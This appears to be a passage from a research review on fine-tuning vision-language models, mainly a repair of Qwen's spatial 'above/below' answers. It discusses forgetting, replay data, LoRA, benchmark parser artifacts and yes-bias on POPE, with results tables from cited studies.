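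In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) give more evidence that training can change how models answer. They taught VLMs five skills in turn, including counting and reading clocks, and tracked eight other benchmarks. Some of the accuracy lost on those benchmarks after training on one skill came back after training on another, without practice on the benchmark tasks. Knowledge erased from the weights would be unlikely to return this way.

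After training on counting, one model began to give ordinary pictures captions like "There are 2 photos in the photo". Zhu and colleagues measured how likely models were to produce a number at each point in a caption. Models that were more likely to do so also tended to lose more on other benchmarks (rank correlation 0.84). This supports the view that a shift in answers causes much of the forgetting, although heavier training could increase both the use of numbers and the forgetting.

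A change in how the model answers is easier to reverse than a lost ability, but it is still a failure for anyone who relies on the answers. Someone who asks the repaired Qwen whether a scarf is on the table gets the wrong answer, even if the model would have picked the right caption.

### Benchmark gains and losses

Qi and Wang registered a set of general benchmarks and a scoring method before testing any trained model on them. The repaired Qwen gained 2.9 points on CV-Bench 2D (95% interval, 1.1 to 4.8) and lost 3.3 on BLINK (1.4 to 5.1). It showed no clear change on CV-Bench 3D, MMVP or MME (a general test of perception and reasoning). Averaged over three runs, the gain on CV-Bench 2D was 2.9 points and the loss on BLINK was 2.8.

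Most of the gain on CV-Bench 2D does not seem to come from the repair of above and below, even though part of the benchmark covers spatial relations. Training on replay alone raised the score by 1.8 points, and both VisMin copies gained at least two. Counting questions improved in every copy, by 2.2 to 3.6 points, while questions about relations improved by at most 2.1.

The drop in accuracy on BLINK is consistent with the two-image problem. On the benchmark's four two-image tasks, accuracy fell by an average of 10.8 points after the repair, compared with 7.3 points after training on replay alone. On single-image tasks, accuracy rose by 0.4 points after the repair. These figures come from one run.

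Both results depend on how the researchers read the answers. A benchmark's scoring program, or parser, must find the chosen option in the model's text, and strict parsers can fail when the answer is a full sentence. On BLINK, the official parser failed on 12.7% of the original Qwen's answers and none of the repaired model's. It therefore turned the 3.3-point loss into a 0.7-point gain, and it raised the gain on CV-Bench 2D from 2.9 points to 6.8. Qi and Wang instead had a language model read any answer that was not simply an option label. In a check, it agreed with a human reader on 59 of 60 such answers.

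The same problem produced an apparent gain of 6.5 points on MMBench, from 77.6% to 84.1%. The official parser failed on 7.4% of the original Qwen's answers but only 1.2% of the repaired model's. On the 1,132 groups of questions where the parser could read both models' answers, each model got exactly 1,000 right. When the language model read the answers instead, the original scored 85.6% and the repaired model 85.3%. Training had taught Qwen to answer in a form the parser could read. MiMo's 31-point gain on MMBench after training on VisionFoundry's data may have a similar explanation.

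The order of the answer options can also distort the measured gain in accuracy. Chodavarapu (2026) trained three VLMs on multiple-choice questions with closely matched wrong answers in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* Averaged over both orders of the options, accuracy on CV-Bench's spatial questions rose by 3.2 points for LLaVA-1.5, 23.1 for LLaVA-NeXT and 6.0 for Idefics2. In the benchmark's original order only, LLaVA-1.5's gain looked twice as large and Idefics2's disappeared, because the models differ in which option position they tend to pick when unsure.

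### Equal repair rates and different biases

Like bare answers and missing replay, other recipe choices made Qwen say "yes" more often without lowering the repair rate. The table compares single training runs. The final recipe gives the yes/no token a weight of 2 and uses 12,000 replay examples. The last three columns use POPE with corrected labels. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct. F1, which combines precision and recall, is averaged over "yes" and "no".

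| Recipe | Repair rate | Right with a black image | Unconditioned pairs | POPE: F1 | POPE: answers "yes" | POPE: precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original Qwen | 10.0 | 1.9 | 87.4 | 93.2 | 44.1 | 92.4 |
| Final recipe | 82.8 | 48.3 | 92.8 | 93.0 | 43.6 | 92.7 |
| Bare yes/no answers | 84.0 | 50.3 | 93.7 | 88.2 | 51.7 | 81.3 |
| Weight 1 | 80.5 | 46.1 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 42.0 | 94.6 |
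| Weight 4 | 83.7 | 48.1 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 45.1 | 90.7 |
| Weight 8 | 83.9 | 53.4 | 93.3 | 91.2 | 46.7 | 88.0 |
| No replay | 84.1 | 54.7 | 93.6 | 78.6 | 65.2 | 66.6 |
| 3,000 replay examples | 83.5 | 53.9 | 92.2 | 91.2 | 47.1 | 87.7 |
| 24,000 replay examples | 82.7 | 48.2 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 41.6 | 94.6 |

Without replay, Qwen has the highest repair rate in the table, but its F1 score on POPE is 14.6 points below the original model's. The share of "yes" answers and their precision show that correct "yes" answers rose from about 41% to 43% of all questions, while wrong ones rose from 3% to 22%. The model found slightly more of the objects that were present but also reported far more that were absent. When the training answers were a bare yes or no, the model wrongly answered "yes" to about 10% of all questions.

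The unconditioned test may have missed this bias partly because it uses almost the same instruction as the training questions, while the benchmarks use their own. A model could learn to answer carefully after the familiar instruction and still answer yes too often after other instructions.

Increasing the weight of the yes/no token from 1 to 8 raised the repair rate by 3.4 points. It also raised accuracy with a black image by 7.3 points and lowered precision on POPE by 6.6 points. At least part of the higher repair rate may therefore come from the model's use of the question wording rather than the image. However, like bare answers, a weight of 8 made the repair depend less on the original phrasing. The repair rate fell by 3.5 points on the reworded questions, compared with 7.5 for the final recipe in the matching run.

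Chodavarapu also found that LLaVA-1.5 became more inclined to say yes on POPE after training, even though the training used three-option questions, none of them yes/no. So this bias can develop without an imbalance between "yes" and "no" in the training answers.

Penalizing "yes" when the model is in use might help the copy of Qwen trained without replay, but the right size of the penalty would probably differ between question formats. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) tested nine such corrections on a VLM and reports that each raised precision but lowered recall enough to reduce the F1 score. That VLM already missed objects more often than it invented them, so a penalty was likely to hurt.

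### How far replay and LoRA protect a model

Replay prevented several other losses in the Qwen repair. Without it, the score on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and hallucination, fell by 8.4 points. On MMVP, the copy trained without replay scored 15.3 points below the one trained with the final recipe. The MMBench score hardly changed without replay when the language model read the answers, so replay would have seemed unnecessary from that benchmark alone.

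Other studies differ on how much replay helps. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) reports that training a finished VLM only on fine distinctions, such as bird species or dog breeds, greatly reduced its general abilities. Mixing these examples with general ones during instruction training gave a better balance.

By contrast, *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that training on equal amounts of general image questions and robot data did not prevent the model from losing general visual skills. Training Qwen3-VL-4B on robot movements alone lowered its POPE score from 88.87% to 0.04%. Since random answers would score about 50%, the model had probably stopped producing usable yes/no answers. Robot movements differ from ordinary questions much more than Qi and Wang's pairs do, so replay may work best when the new task resembles the old ones.

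The source of the training answers matters too. In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B to solve jigsaw puzzles, a task on which it had scored zero. They compared training on answers alone, on explanations written by GPT-4o, and on correct explanations the model had produced during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.

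| Training | Puzzles solved | POPE | MMStar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before | 0% | 86.2 | 62.8 |
| Bare answers | 80% | 16.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o's explanations | 78% | 74.1 | 59.1 |
| The model's own explanations | 81% | 83.1 | 60.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 75% | 86.0 | 64.4 |

All four methods taught the task about equally well, but their side effects differed greatly. This supports Qi and Wang's use of explanations in the repair data and of the original Qwen's own answers in the replay data. It also suggests using the model's own correct explanations in the repair data, which they did not try. The collapse with bare answers was less uniform in the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Its POPE score fell by only one point, but its accuracy at locating described objects fell from 88.8% to 6.1% on one test.

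LoRA alone offers limited protection for a model's existing abilities. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) trained a small VLM to predict which generated images people prefer. Small LoRA updates, or training only the last four layers, preserved slightly more visual understanding than training all the weights, but predicted preferences less accurately. None of the trained models came close to the original model's visual understanding.

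Which weights a repair changes may matter more than how many it changes. Zhu and colleagues compared training the whole language part of LLaVA-OneVision with training only its attention layers, which control how information moves between tokens. Without replay, training the whole language part raised scores on each new skill by an average of 31.8 points but lowered scores on other benchmarks by 23.3. Training only the attention layers raised new-skill scores by 24.9 points and lowered the others by 0.6. On Qwen2.5-VL, training only the attention layers gained almost as much as training the whole language part and lost nothing on other benchmarks, but on LLaVA-NeXT it still lost 7.7 points.

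Qi and Wang's LoRA changes both the attention layers and the layers between them. Zhu and colleagues found that the in-between layers were responsible for most of the shift in answers. Restricting the same repair to the attention layers would test whether Qwen can learn "above" and "below" without also learning to answer too briefly or say yes too often.
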